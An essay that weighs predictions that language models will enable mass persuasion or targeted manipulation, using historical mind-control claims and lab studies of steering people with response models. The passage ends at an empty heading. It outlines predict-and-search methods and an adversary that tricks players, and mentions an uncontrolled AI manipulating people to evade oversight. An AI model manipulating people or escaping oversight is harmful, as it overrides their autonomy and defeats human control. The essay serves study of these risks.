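# Predicting the use of mind-manipulation techniques: mass persuasion, discord and targeted harm through conversation

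## What is being predicted, and what would have to be true?

A language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots are language models that companies have trained further to hold conversations. Some researchers and forecasters predict that this technology, combined with detailed knowledge of how minds respond to what they see and read, will produce usable instructions for persuading, dividing or harming people through dialogue. The strong form of the prediction is that a user will be able to describe a target and a goal, and a machine will return the words that achieve it. The weak form is only that language models already do some of this and will get better at it.

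The oldest feared use is propaganda, where a government, party or company shifts the opinions of a whole population. Someone sowing discord wants groups that have to live together to loathe each other, and doesn't care what anyone ends up believing. The same skill could also be used to harm a chosen person, for instance by persuading them to hand over their savings or hurt themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a more distant worry, that an AI system no longer under human control could use manipulation to evade oversight.

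### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. A doctor who gets a patient to take a tablet by showing them a year of blood-pressure readings has persuaded the patient. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. A car dealer who invents a second buyer to rush a customer into signing has manipulated the customer. Coercion attaches a penalty to refusal. A landlord who tells a tenant to drop a complaint or lose the flat coerces the tenant without changing their opinion of the complaint. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents influence one another, makes the same distinction between persuasion and coercion. A persuaded agent acts because it has come to prefer the act, while a coerced one acts to avoid or reduce a penalty.

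This usage is close to that of El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper mainly from Google DeepMind. They count both manipulation and "rational persuasion", which relies on facts and sound reasons, as forms of persuasion. They define deception as manipulation that plants a false belief. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical research and shame the client's body in the same session.

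Scholars also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) define it as hidden influence, while El-Sayed and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Klenk, who offers counterexamples. A parent's guilt trip, for example, is usually in plain sight. If manipulation must be hidden, a chatbot that announced its aim would not be manipulating anyone, however hard it played on their fears.

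A machine can persuade people without anyone intending it to. For that reason, Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, leave intent out of their definition of persuasion. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In 2022, he was checking a conversational model called LaMDA for discriminatory language and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not wanted.

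El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harm, which comes from how the person was influenced. They find process harm only in manipulation, which damages a person's autonomy whether or not anything bad follows. A customer manipulated into buying a car suffers a process harm even if the car is a bargain. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm, as when an AI system gives a user honest reasons for a healthier diet and the user goes on to develop an eating disorder.

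They concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a follow-up to that work, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add that a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release, when the outcomes have yet to happen. Outcomes matter more for the prediction, though, because if well-chosen true facts turned out to persuade people best, a propagandist could do a great deal of damage with no process harm.

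### What a manual would be

A manual of persuasion here means a procedure that takes a goal and a description of a person and reliably produces words that achieve the goal. It could be a document or a program that anyone could query. Books on rhetoric and salesmanship don't qualify because they give only general advice, and applying it well takes talent.

A little notation makes the idea exact. Let *x* be what the user knows about the person, *m* a message and *g* the goal. A response model is a model trained to predict how people will react to an input, whether in choices, beliefs or brain activity. Here it would estimate *p*(*g* | *x*, *m*), the probability that a person described by *x* reaches *g* after reading *m*. The manual then searches for the message with the highest estimate:

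*m\** = argmax over *m* of *p*(*g* | *x*, *m*)

The procedure counts as a manual only if the true probability under *m\** is high, and much higher than it would have been with ordinary words. If 60 percent of customers would have bought the car anyway and the chosen message raises that to 62 percent, the dealer benefits, but the procedure falls well short of this standard. In a conversation, *m* is a rule for choosing each reply based on everything the other person has said so far, rather than a single message.

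*Persuasion Tools*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), opens with a remark by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about the risks of AI. Dai imagined a system that takes any conclusion and a target audience and returns "the most convincing arguments for it". He suggested that nobody could then join a discussion without risking their values. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguished tools that analyse audiences, choose what people see, chat with the target, or coach a human persuader. He expected progress mainly because such tools improve along with AI and large-scale data collection, both of which were advancing fast. He also thought that many strategies of persuasion are too fiddly for a human to perfect. A salesman never sees the same kind of customer often enough to learn what works at the third turn of the conversation, but a system with records of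 millions of conversations might learn it.

Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation, and he expected only gradual progress, improving defences, and some deterioration in how well societies reason together. He also quoted a reply to Dai from a commenter called Benquo, who asked whether most people already live in the world Dai feared. People who cannot trust clever arguments may ignore them and judge whether the speaker seems to be a friend. If that is right, people have long had a defence against a machine that produces better arguments.

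A year later, Kokotajlo used the idea in a scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), in which propagandists study their audience's reactions and use them as a reward signal, the score a model learns to raise during training. In an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, but that the true effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he had predicted.

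*Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (Chaudhary and Penn, 2024) describes how this could work. The two Cambridge researchers survey work in which social scientists use language models as stand-ins for human respondents, or "silicon subjects". They also discuss "silicon societies", where many simulated people interact. One set of simulated surveys cost $29. An operator could try messages on a simulated population first and send real people only the ones that worked. Chaudhary and Penn are doubtful about the science. They cite a finding that GPT-3.5 tended to answer nuanced survey questions as if there were one correct answer, which real populations do not do. They worry that people will use cheap simulations whether or not they are accurate. The paper brings together capabilities that others had shown separately and runs no experiment of its own, so it does not establish whether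 those capabilities would work together.

### Four premises

The prediction depends on four claims:

1. A response model can predict, at least partly, how people will respond to an input.
2. Someone can search those predictions for inputs that produce a wanted response.
3. Conversation can deliver such inputs.
4. Someone can reach the targets and wants to.

Each can fail while the others hold. A weather service predicts rain quite well and cannot make any.

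Predictions of how much a conversation will shift someone's beliefs are still rough. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain seek everyday advice from an AI assistant, which in some conditions pursued a hidden goal, and measured a relevant belief before and after. They then tested how well language models could predict the shifts. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. Such predictions can account for roughly 9 to 25 percent of the variation between people (the square of the correlation). Some models also overestimated the shifts overall, and others underestimated them.

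A response model learns from ordinary messages, but a search for the most effective message leads to unusual ones, where the model has the least data and makes the most errors. Testing messages on real people and learning from the results would address this, though opinions differ on how easy that is. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well because the task is short and feedback is quick and plentiful. Kokotajlo, talking to Collier, called it a substantial technical problem to measure whether a person is in fact being influenced and to train on that signal. Both are probably right about different signals. Clicks and minutes of attention are easy to collect, but a propagandist would want to optimize for lasting changes of belief, which are harder to measure.

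On delivery, El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust to each answer and, over a long acquaintance, influence someone in steps too small to notice. But the target can also argue back, change the subject or leave. Chaudhary and Penn rest much of their case on Cicero, an AI agent that Meta announced in 2022 for the board game Diplomacy, in which players bargain in private and often betray each other. Cicero predicted what the other players intended, made a plan, and wrote messages to fit it. As Burtell and Woodside recount, it came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was a machine. This is real evidence that a program can combine a model of people with purposeful talk. But Diplomacy has a fixed map, a short list of legal moves and a clear winner, and most real-life arguments lack these. Kokotajlo also recalls that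 Meta kept Cicero anonymous because its researchers thought players who knew it was a machine could trick it into giving its position away.

Motive is the easiest condition to accept. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates annual spending at hundreds of billions of dollars on digital advertising and tens of billions on propaganda. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift towards those with money, personal data and AI experts, and they warn that a ban on commercial use could leave the technology to states and criminals. Reaching people is less certain, because they have to read the message or stay in the conversation, and most people ignore most of what strangers send them.

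The feared uses depend on these premises to different degrees. A propagandist can succeed with poor predictions, since swaying two voters in a hundred may decide a close election. Someone who wants to harm a particular person needs the procedure to work on that person, so averages don't help. Someone who wants to sow discord needs to predict how two groups will react to the same words, which is the idea behind so-called scissor statements, but doesn't need either group to agree.

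### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers can tell whether a chatbot persuades people only if they know what those people would have thought without it. In the usual experiment, participants rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk to the persuading model, and everyone rates the statement again at the end. Shen and colleagues used a continuous slider instead of a few fixed answers because it picks up small shifts and gives people who start near either end room to move.

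Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk to a persuader may already be open to changing their minds. A control group is needed because people's answers drift a little when they are asked a second time, regardless of what happened in between. In many trials, the control group also talks to the same model, but about an unrelated subject, so that both groups spend the same time chatting.

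Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its centre to cars" from 0 to 100, and are split into two equal groups that each average 50. One group talks to a persuading chatbot and then averages 58. The other talks to the same model about cooking and then averages 51. The persuasion effect is (58 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 7 percentage points. This is a shift in average agreement and doesn't mean that 7% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 70 while the rest stayed put.

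To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. With an SD of 28 points, the 7-point effect here is 7 / 28 = 0.25 SD. If people's answers varied half as much, the same 7 points would be 0.5 SD, so a large effect in SDs can partly reflect how much people already agree on the question.

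The result is more precise with more participants. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two groups of 1,000 people is 1.96 × 20 × √(2/1000), or about 1.8 points. With 50 people in each group, it is about 7.8 points, which is too large to distinguish a 7-point effect from no effect.

The measured effect can depend as much on the control group as on the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their control group read information cards slanted towards one side, so their figures show how much more effect a conversation has than one-sided reading. In the car example, if the control group had read such cards and ended at 55, the chatbot's measured effect would be 3 points instead of 7.

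A changed rating also doesn't show that someone will act differently. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland's work from the 1950s, warn that people can seem persuaded and then behave as they did before. For this reason, some experimenters ask participants again weeks later. Akbulut and colleagues went beyond ratings by giving participants the chance to commit themselves in principle and then to commit money.

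Counting manipulative tactics takes much less work than any of this, but it is not an adequate substitute. In the same nine studies, how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successful the model was. Shen and colleagues scored their conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

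## What became of earlier predictions of control over minds?

Salesmen, intelligence officers and psychologists have claimed several times since the 1950s that minds could be controlled. For four of those claims, there is enough evidence to compare them with what happened.

### Vicary's hidden advertisements

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher whose business was failing, called a press conference to announce an experiment. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he said he had spent six weeks that summer flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. The flashes were too short for anyone to read. Marsha Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* reports his claim that popcorn sales rose 57.5 percent and Coca-Cola sales 18.1 percent.

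If Vicary's slogans had raised sales as he claimed, they would have been a crude method of control, with one message working on a whole audience without any knowledge of the people in it. But he never disclosed how he had controlled the experiment, and hot weather or a film about a picnic might also have sold drinks. First Things' *Eat Popcorn* recounts that in January 1958 he flashed his popcorn slogan before members of Congress, officials and reporters, but this didn't show that the slogan influenced anyone. He never reproduced the sales. In 1962 he admitted to the magazine *Advertising Age* that his data were "too small to be meaningful", as Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* reports. James Twitchell, who wrote a history of American advertising, thinks he made the results up.

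In 2006, however, Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus reported laboratory experiments in which flashing the name of an iced tea didn't make people thirsty, but did make those who were already thirsty, and only them, more likely to choose that brand.

### Brainwashing and MKUltra

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 to describe Chinese methods of political indoctrination. He claimed that Russian and Chinese psychologists had combined Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes with modern technology to manipulate minds. Events in the Korean War seemed to support his claim. The historian Charlie Williams (2019) recounts in *On ‘modified human agents’* that Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured American airmen confessed to germ warfare, and that after the armistice 21 American prisoners and one Briton chose to go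 to China instead of home.

In *Brainwashing* (1960), Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found virtually no ideological conversion among the several thousand prisoners of war. Many had signed peace petitions or made broadcasts, but mostly to survive captivity. Schein also thought the link to Pavlov very doubtful. Chinese documents declassified much later indicate that by the middle of 1951 the camp authorities had essentially given up on converting the Americans and settled for controlling them.

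Schein did find that some Western civilians held in Chinese prisons really changed their beliefs. Their jailers cut them off from the outside world, exhausted them, and put them in cells with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform. The cellmates attacked and coached the newcomer day and night. Once his old view of himself broke down, he could regain human company by judging his past as they did. Perhaps 50 Westerners went through the full treatment. Even among them, lasting conversion was rare and depended on an earlier leaning in that direction, and several wondered after their return how they could have believed what they had professed. In the CIA's review of *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein's longer book on the subject, the reviewer concluded that the Russians and Chinese understood the mechanisms "no better than we".

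By then the CIA had spent a decade looking for a way to control minds. Its Project BLUEBIRD began in 1950, partly to learn whether special interrogation techniques could be used to control a person. MKUltra followed in 1953 under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the record of a joint hearing, shows how large MKUltra was. Stansfield Turner, then head of the CIA, listed 149 subprojects on subjects including drugs, hypnosis, sleep and magicians' sleight of hand. Senator Edward Kennedy counted 86 universities and other institutions that had taken part, many without knowing who was paying.

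Some early reports were enthusiastic. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes a 1952 memo in which officers called interrogations with drugs and hypnosis "entirely successful". But nobody developed these methods into a dependable tool. The CIA's inspector general reported in 1963 that, as of 1960, the agency knew of no effective truth serum or "recruitment pill", though he did credit drugs with "real progress" in support of interrogation. Turner agreed with a senator that the experiments had produced few useful results, calling this "basically correct". John Gittinger, a former CIA psychologist, testified that by about 1962 he and his colleagues had stopped believing in any esoteric device and had decided that brainwashing was largely isolation and long stress under interrogation.

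Gottlieb shut down the successor programme in 1972. John Marks quotes Gottlieb's closing memo in *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* (1979). In it, Gottlieb called the materials and techniques "too unpredictable in their effect on individual human beings" for operational use. He and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had most of the files burned in 1973, so nobody can rule out a hidden success. But it would be strange for Gottlieb to abandon a method that worked and then tell his colleagues in secret that it didn't.

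The programme was much better at damaging people than at controlling them. Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window in 1953, days after CIA officers had put LSD in his drink. In Montreal the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, whom the CIA secretly funded, tried to erase and reprogram patients' minds with electroshock, induced sleep and recordings played on a loop. When Gottlieb cut back the work in 1964, Marks writes, he dropped the search for a truth drug and kept the substances that could predictably disorient, discredit, injure or kill. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, later wore down chosen individuals without needing to change their beliefs.

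Scientists outside the agency made large promises too. John Lilly, a neurophysiologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, wrote in a classified paper in the late 1950s that electrodes and isolation could lead to "push-button" control of motivation. According to Williams, Lilly's research ended in a training manual for exploring one's own consciousness. Donald Hebb of McGill University got a more modest result. He kept student volunteers for up to three days with almost nothing to see, hear or touch, and let them listen to recorded arguments for the existence of ghosts and other paranormal phenomena. Two weeks later some of them, unlike the control group, went to the library for books on psychical research.

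### Skinner's technology of behaviour

B. F. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist, made the broadest of the four predictions and had the best laboratory results behind it. He could shape what rats and pigeons did, often very precisely, by choosing which of their actions brought food, and he expected the same principles to work on whole societies. *Skinner's Utopia*, a Time profile about his 1971 book *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, reports his certainty that a "behavioral technology" could shape human conduct as exactly as a chemical reaction. He also feared the science, and *bill jackson's shortform* describes his belief that it would become a kind of weapon of mass destruction as it improved.

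Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist who opposed Skinner on much else, also wrote of psychology's progress towards an "if-then" science, in which known conditions predictably lead to known behaviours. His essay *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior* warns that few people saw how far the field had come.

In a 1971 essay (chomsky.info), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that Skinner's claims about people had little to do with his experiments. His best argument comes from his 1959 review of Skinner's book on language. Suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that some Dutch quality of the painting controlled the remark. But the same person might have said that the picture clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, and Skinner would then have named some other quality. He could identify the cause only after hearing the remark, so he had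 no model for predicting what people would say in conversation.

Skinner's methods worked where somebody controlled the rewards. For example, clinics that give drug users vouchers for clean tests get more clean tests. Outside such settings, results ranged from striking successes to failures. Skinner blamed the culture. Overcoming Bias' *Skinner’s One Ring To Rule Culture* quotes him complaining that a preference for inconspicuous control had condemned well-meaning people to weak measures. A simpler explanation is that people can usually find rewards elsewhere, unlike a pigeon in a box with one source of food.

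### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 American election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told audiences that the firm held thousands of data points on every American adult and could predict each person's personality and tailor advertisements to it.

The idea drew on a 2013 paper by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, which showed that the pages people "like" on Facebook predict their scores on personality tests, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, then gathered Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica through a quiz app that also collected information about its users' friends. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people.

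Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, seized Cambridge Analytica's equipment and reported to Parliament in October 2020. It found that the company had mostly used standard methods of analysis, and thought it had probably exaggerated how much data it had. Some staff had doubted the accuracy of the work and worried about how it compared with what the company was telling outsiders. Aleksandr Kogan, who produced personality profiles for the company, estimated that they were six times more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than to get all five right.

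The breach of privacy was serious, but there is no good evidence that the profiles changed the election. Trump's campaign staff said they hadn't used them, and nobody compared voters who saw personality-matched advertisements with similar voters who did not. Later experiments on personalization tested the idea far more directly than the company did.

### How much ordinary campaigning persuades

Researchers have measured the effects of the leaflets, phone calls and television that Nix's clients were competing with. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published a meta-analysis of 49 field experiments in American general elections, mostly testing canvassing, calls and post. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before an election could produce a shift in opinion that researchers detected straight afterwards, but it faded before voting day.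 Campaigns did better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

Campaign advertisements seem to have a small effect on voters. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people during and after the 2016 primaries, using real presidential advertisements. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, a little over 1% of the scale's range, and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. These effects varied little with the message, the sponsor or the viewer. If each voter were especially susceptible to a particular kind of message, some pairings of viewer and advertisement should have produced noticeably larger effects.

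Heavy advertising can have a larger effect for a short time. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized when and where a candidate for governor of Texas advertised on television in 2006. The ads raised his support by several points, but most of the gain was gone a week later. Conversation has sometimes had a longer-lasting effect. In an experiment in Miami that Broockman and Kalla published in 2016, canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes and invited them to recall being judged for being different. The voters were still less prejudiced against transgender people three months later.

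A one-point shift on a 0 to 100 scale is a normal effect for a single political advertisement, and a ten-point shift would be extraordinary. A lasting change in votes is harder to achieve than either.

### What the failures had in common

The most basic problem was that these methods predicted people's responses poorly. Vicary's method took no account of who was watching, Gottlieb found that the same drug affected people in different ways, and Kogan's profiles usually got at least one thing wrong about a person that mattered for the sales pitch. Slow or missing feedback then kept the methods from improving. Kennedy told the 1977 hearing that the officers who monitored the CIA's covert drug tests were not qualified observers and could seldom reach a subject after the first few hours. Gottlieb put the number of tests on unwitting people at about 40. In the Chinese prison cells, by contrast,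 cellmates watched a prisoner constantly and could respond to everything he said.

The people making these claims also had reasons to exaggerate. Vicary and Nix wanted clients. CIA officers were afraid of falling behind, and Turner agreed that MKUltra had continued after the agency learned that foreign powers didn't have the drug it feared. *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator* recounts that experts who studied communist interrogation admitted their more sober findings had done almost nothing to change popular ideas of brainwashing. Gittinger complained that the film *The Manchurian Candidate* had "made something impossible look plausible".

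Language models change the first two conditions considerably. Their training text contains many examples of people replying to one another, which Skinner's theory failed to explain. Even so, the forecasts of belief change that Shen and colleagues tested were not much more accurate than predictions of personality from Facebook likes. Feedback has improved far more. An experimenter can now run a trial with thousands of conversations in a few days and drop a failing method within a week.

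Firms that sell persuasion have as much reason as ever to exaggerate, because they profit from seeming powerful. But outsiders can rent many of the same models and run their own trials, which nobody could do with Cambridge Analytica's profiles. And a chatbot, unlike the Chinese jailers, cannot physically keep anyone in the conversation.

The failure of earlier predictions doesn't show that the next one will fail. If the four predictions were similar enough to treat as repeated trials, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a short record, would give a fifth a (0 + 1) / (4 + 2) chance of success, or one in six. But they were not much alike, and a failure with LSD is weak evidence about conversation. Forecasts can also come true decades late. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and a computer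 beat the reigning champion in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

Jackson thinks Skinner's idea was correct but too underpowered to be useful at the time. That may be right about modest influence, which people plainly have over one another, but it is less convincing about control. Schein's prisoners had lost their sleep, their privacy and all contact with home, and most of them still didn't convert, so their captors' lack of a better model of the mind can't have been the only obstacle.

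## Can a model of how people respond be used to steer them?

Researchers have done this in a few laboratory tasks. They trained a program to imitate how people respond, searched for inputs that pushed the imitation towards a chosen response, and then got more of that response from people whose data wasn't used in the training. The tasks were small, such as picking squares on a screen, sharing out pennies, and reading six-word sentences in a brain scanner. Beliefs are harder to predict, and most research on them covers only some of these steps.

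### The predict-and-search loop

Suppose a charity has sent out 50,000 appeal letters and knows who gave what. It trains a response model on those records to estimate how likely a household is to give after reading a particular letter. It then has a computer draft 10,000 new letters and keeps the one for which the model gives the highest estimate. It posts that letter to a random half of a new list of households and its usual letter to the other half. If the new letter brings in more money, the charity has used a model to steer people. It can then add the results to its records and repeat the process.

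The charity can't safely skip the final test, because the search may have picked an unusual letter that the model misjudges. If the charity asked for between £5 and £50 in its old letters, and people gave more when it asked for more, the model may predict a very good response to a request for £5,000. Machine-learning researchers call this extrapolation error. A search makes it worse because it picks the letters the model overrates most.

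Steering someone through a conversation or a game requires a search over strategies, because each move should depend on what the other person has just done. Researchers usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many strategies and shifts towards those that score higher. This may take hundreds of thousands of attempts, far more than real people would sit through, so researchers train the program against the response model instead.

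### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used models of how people respond to steer their choices in three tasks. In the main task, a player repeatedly chooses between two squares. After each choice, the player sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a program called the adversary secretly sets whether each square will pay out on that turn. Its goal is to get the player to choose one particular square, say the left one, as often as possible. But it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it can't always reward left and never reward right.

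The researchers trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played a version of the game with no adversary. The network learned to estimate which square a player would pick next from the player's past choices and rewards. The researchers then froze the network and trained the adversary against it, giving the adversary a point each time the simulated player chose the target square. Next, 157 new people played against the trained adversary online. During the game, the network processed each person's choices and passed a running summary to the adversary.

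The new players chose the target square 70 percent of the time. The simulated player had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time.

The adversary exploits the fact that players learn only from rewards they receive. It starts by rewarding the left square several times in a row. Once the player has settled on left, the adversary assigns rewards to the right square on turns when the player is unlikely to choose it, which uses up the quota without the player noticing. It rewards left only now and then, which is enough to keep the player there and saves rewards for later. If the player tries the right square, a short burst of rewards on the left brings them back. Some simulated players tend to try right once and then return to left. For them, the adversary puts a reward on the right square just after they switch back.

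A player who prefers the square that has been rewarded more often is drawing a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. The adversary controls the rewards, as Skinner did with his pigeons, and it also uses a model of how players respond to decide when to give each reward.

A model used to steer a player has to fit that player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a textbook algorithm that keeps a running score for each option, and got it to choose the target option 73.4 percent of the time. When they swapped the two adversaries, most of the effect disappeared. The adversary designed for people led the algorithm to the target only 55.2 percent of the time, and the one designed for the algorithm led the simulated people there 58.1 percent of the time. If the adversaries had found a method that biases any learner, the swap would have made little difference.

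With equal rewards, players might be expected to choose each square half the time. Measured from that 50 percent baseline, the adversary moved the simulated player by 26.4 points and real people by 20, so about three-quarters of the effect carried over. The researchers suggest that the effect may have been smaller in real people because the new players differed from the original 484. The network may also have extrapolated poorly, since the original players had met ordinary sequences of rewards and the adversary produced strange ones. To limit this problem, the researchers kept their networks very small, with at most ten units. They also proposed retraining the network on the results of each attack and trying again, which they expected would often bring people's behaviour closer to the target.

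The second task tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could choose only when the rare symbols appeared, and it had no information about the individual player. It put more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't come to expect them. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the symbols in random order. Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, though the adversary had very little information or control.

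The third task is the most like dealing with another person. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any amount to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, the adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this confidence trick through practice alone, and earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. When the researchers changed the goal to equal earnings, the adversary narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

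Even in the trust game, the adversary had only five possible moves, from repaying nothing to repaying everything. Someone steering a conversation can say almost anything at each turn, so there are far more strategies for a search to find and far more responses that the model could predict wrongly.

### Steering brain activity

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that predicts the brain's response to sentences can be used to steer that response. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers measured the average response in the language network, a group of regions mainly on the left side of the brain that people use to understand and produce language. They then ran the same sentences through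 GPT2-XL, an early language model, and fitted a regression to predict the brain's response from the model's internal activity.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.38 with the measured responses to sentences it had not been trained on. Because the scans were noisy, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.56. The researchers then searched about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text and selected the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest.

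They tested these on new people. Three participants read the selected sentences one at a time, mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the "drive" sentences raised the response by 85.7 percent and the "suppress" sentences lowered it by 97.5 percent. Four other participants read the sentences in blocks of one type. For them, the increase was only 12.9 percent and the decrease 56.6 percent. The direction was the same in both designs, but the increase was more than six times as large in the first, and there were too few participants to tell which result is more typical.

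The drive sentences that the search found included "Turin loves me not, nor will" and "Jiffy Lube of -- of therapies, yes." The suppress sentences included "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues found that the language network responds more strongly to surprising sentences, and that how well formed a sentence is also matters a great deal. This has little to do with persuasion. Slogans chosen this way would be gibberish, and although the participants' language areas worked harder on the odd sentences, the experiment gave them no claim to accept or reject.

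The researchers also tried altering random sentences step by step to push the predicted response up or down. In two participants, the sentences altered to raise the response increased it by 57 percent, but the ones meant to lower it didn't. Many of those had turned into something like lists of words, which the training sentences didn't include. This is extrapolation error again, and it appeared as soon as the search could make up sentences instead of choosing from ones people had written.

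A search can sometimes influence people without any human data. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes experiments with pictures changed very slightly to fool image-recognition software, which might confidently mistake a vase for a cat. The experimenters showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. More often than chance, people chose the version that the software took for a cat, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They still saw a vase, and usually felt that they were guessing. The influence could sway a choice between two nearly identical pictures, but it was weak, like that of the flashed name of an iced tea, which affected only people who were already thirsty.

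### A general model of brain responses

In May 2026, researchers at Meta released TRIBE v2, a much broader response model described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026). It takes video, sound and text and predicts the fMRI response across the whole brain. The researchers used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. They trained the model mostly on scans from 25 people who had each spent many hours in a scanner, and used the other 695 people's scans mainly to test it.

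TRIBE v2 is best at predicting the average response of a group. In the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions for people outside the training data had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice that of the median participant's own scan. Any one person's scan matches the average less closely because it contains a lot of noise and personal quirks. Predicting an individual's responses well required training the model further on up to an hour of that person's scans, which a stranger who wanted to target them would rarely have.

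The model also reproduced several classic findings without special training. For example, it predicted activity in the right brain areas when people look at faces or places, and when they hear about emotional pain compared with physical pain. Its accuracy kept rising as the researchers added data.

*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested whether TRIBE v2's predictions reproduced some of the best-known maps in the brain. In a real brain, each half of the visual field activates the visual cortex on the opposite side, and the auditory cortex is arranged by pitch. TRIBE v2 predicted neither pattern. It missed the visual one because it averages the features of each video frame over space, which discards their locations. Strawa found no similar explanation for the missing pitch map. The model did much better on motion. Of the 1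 percent of points on the brain's surface that it predicted would respond most to movement, 22 percent lay in the main motion area, which covers 0.42 percent of the surface.

*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) compared TRIBE v2's predictions with an earlier study of people looking at two kinds of chart. The model correctly predicted which chart would produce the stronger response in 11 of 14 brain regions. Random guessing would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because the regions are not independent. The agreement was mostly in areas that process vision. People in the original study also answered questions about the charts, and Nasirzadeh Orang and While found no straightforward way to give TRIBE v2 a question or a task.

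TRIBE v2 is of limited use for persuasion. d'Ascoli and colleagues say that it treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't yet model how the brain produces behaviour. Someone could combine it with a search like Tuckute's to look for videos that activate a chosen brain region. But to change people's minds, they would also need to know which patterns of activity go with a change of mind about, say, a tax or a candidate. It is much easier to show people a message and ask them what they think.

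### Predicting changes of belief

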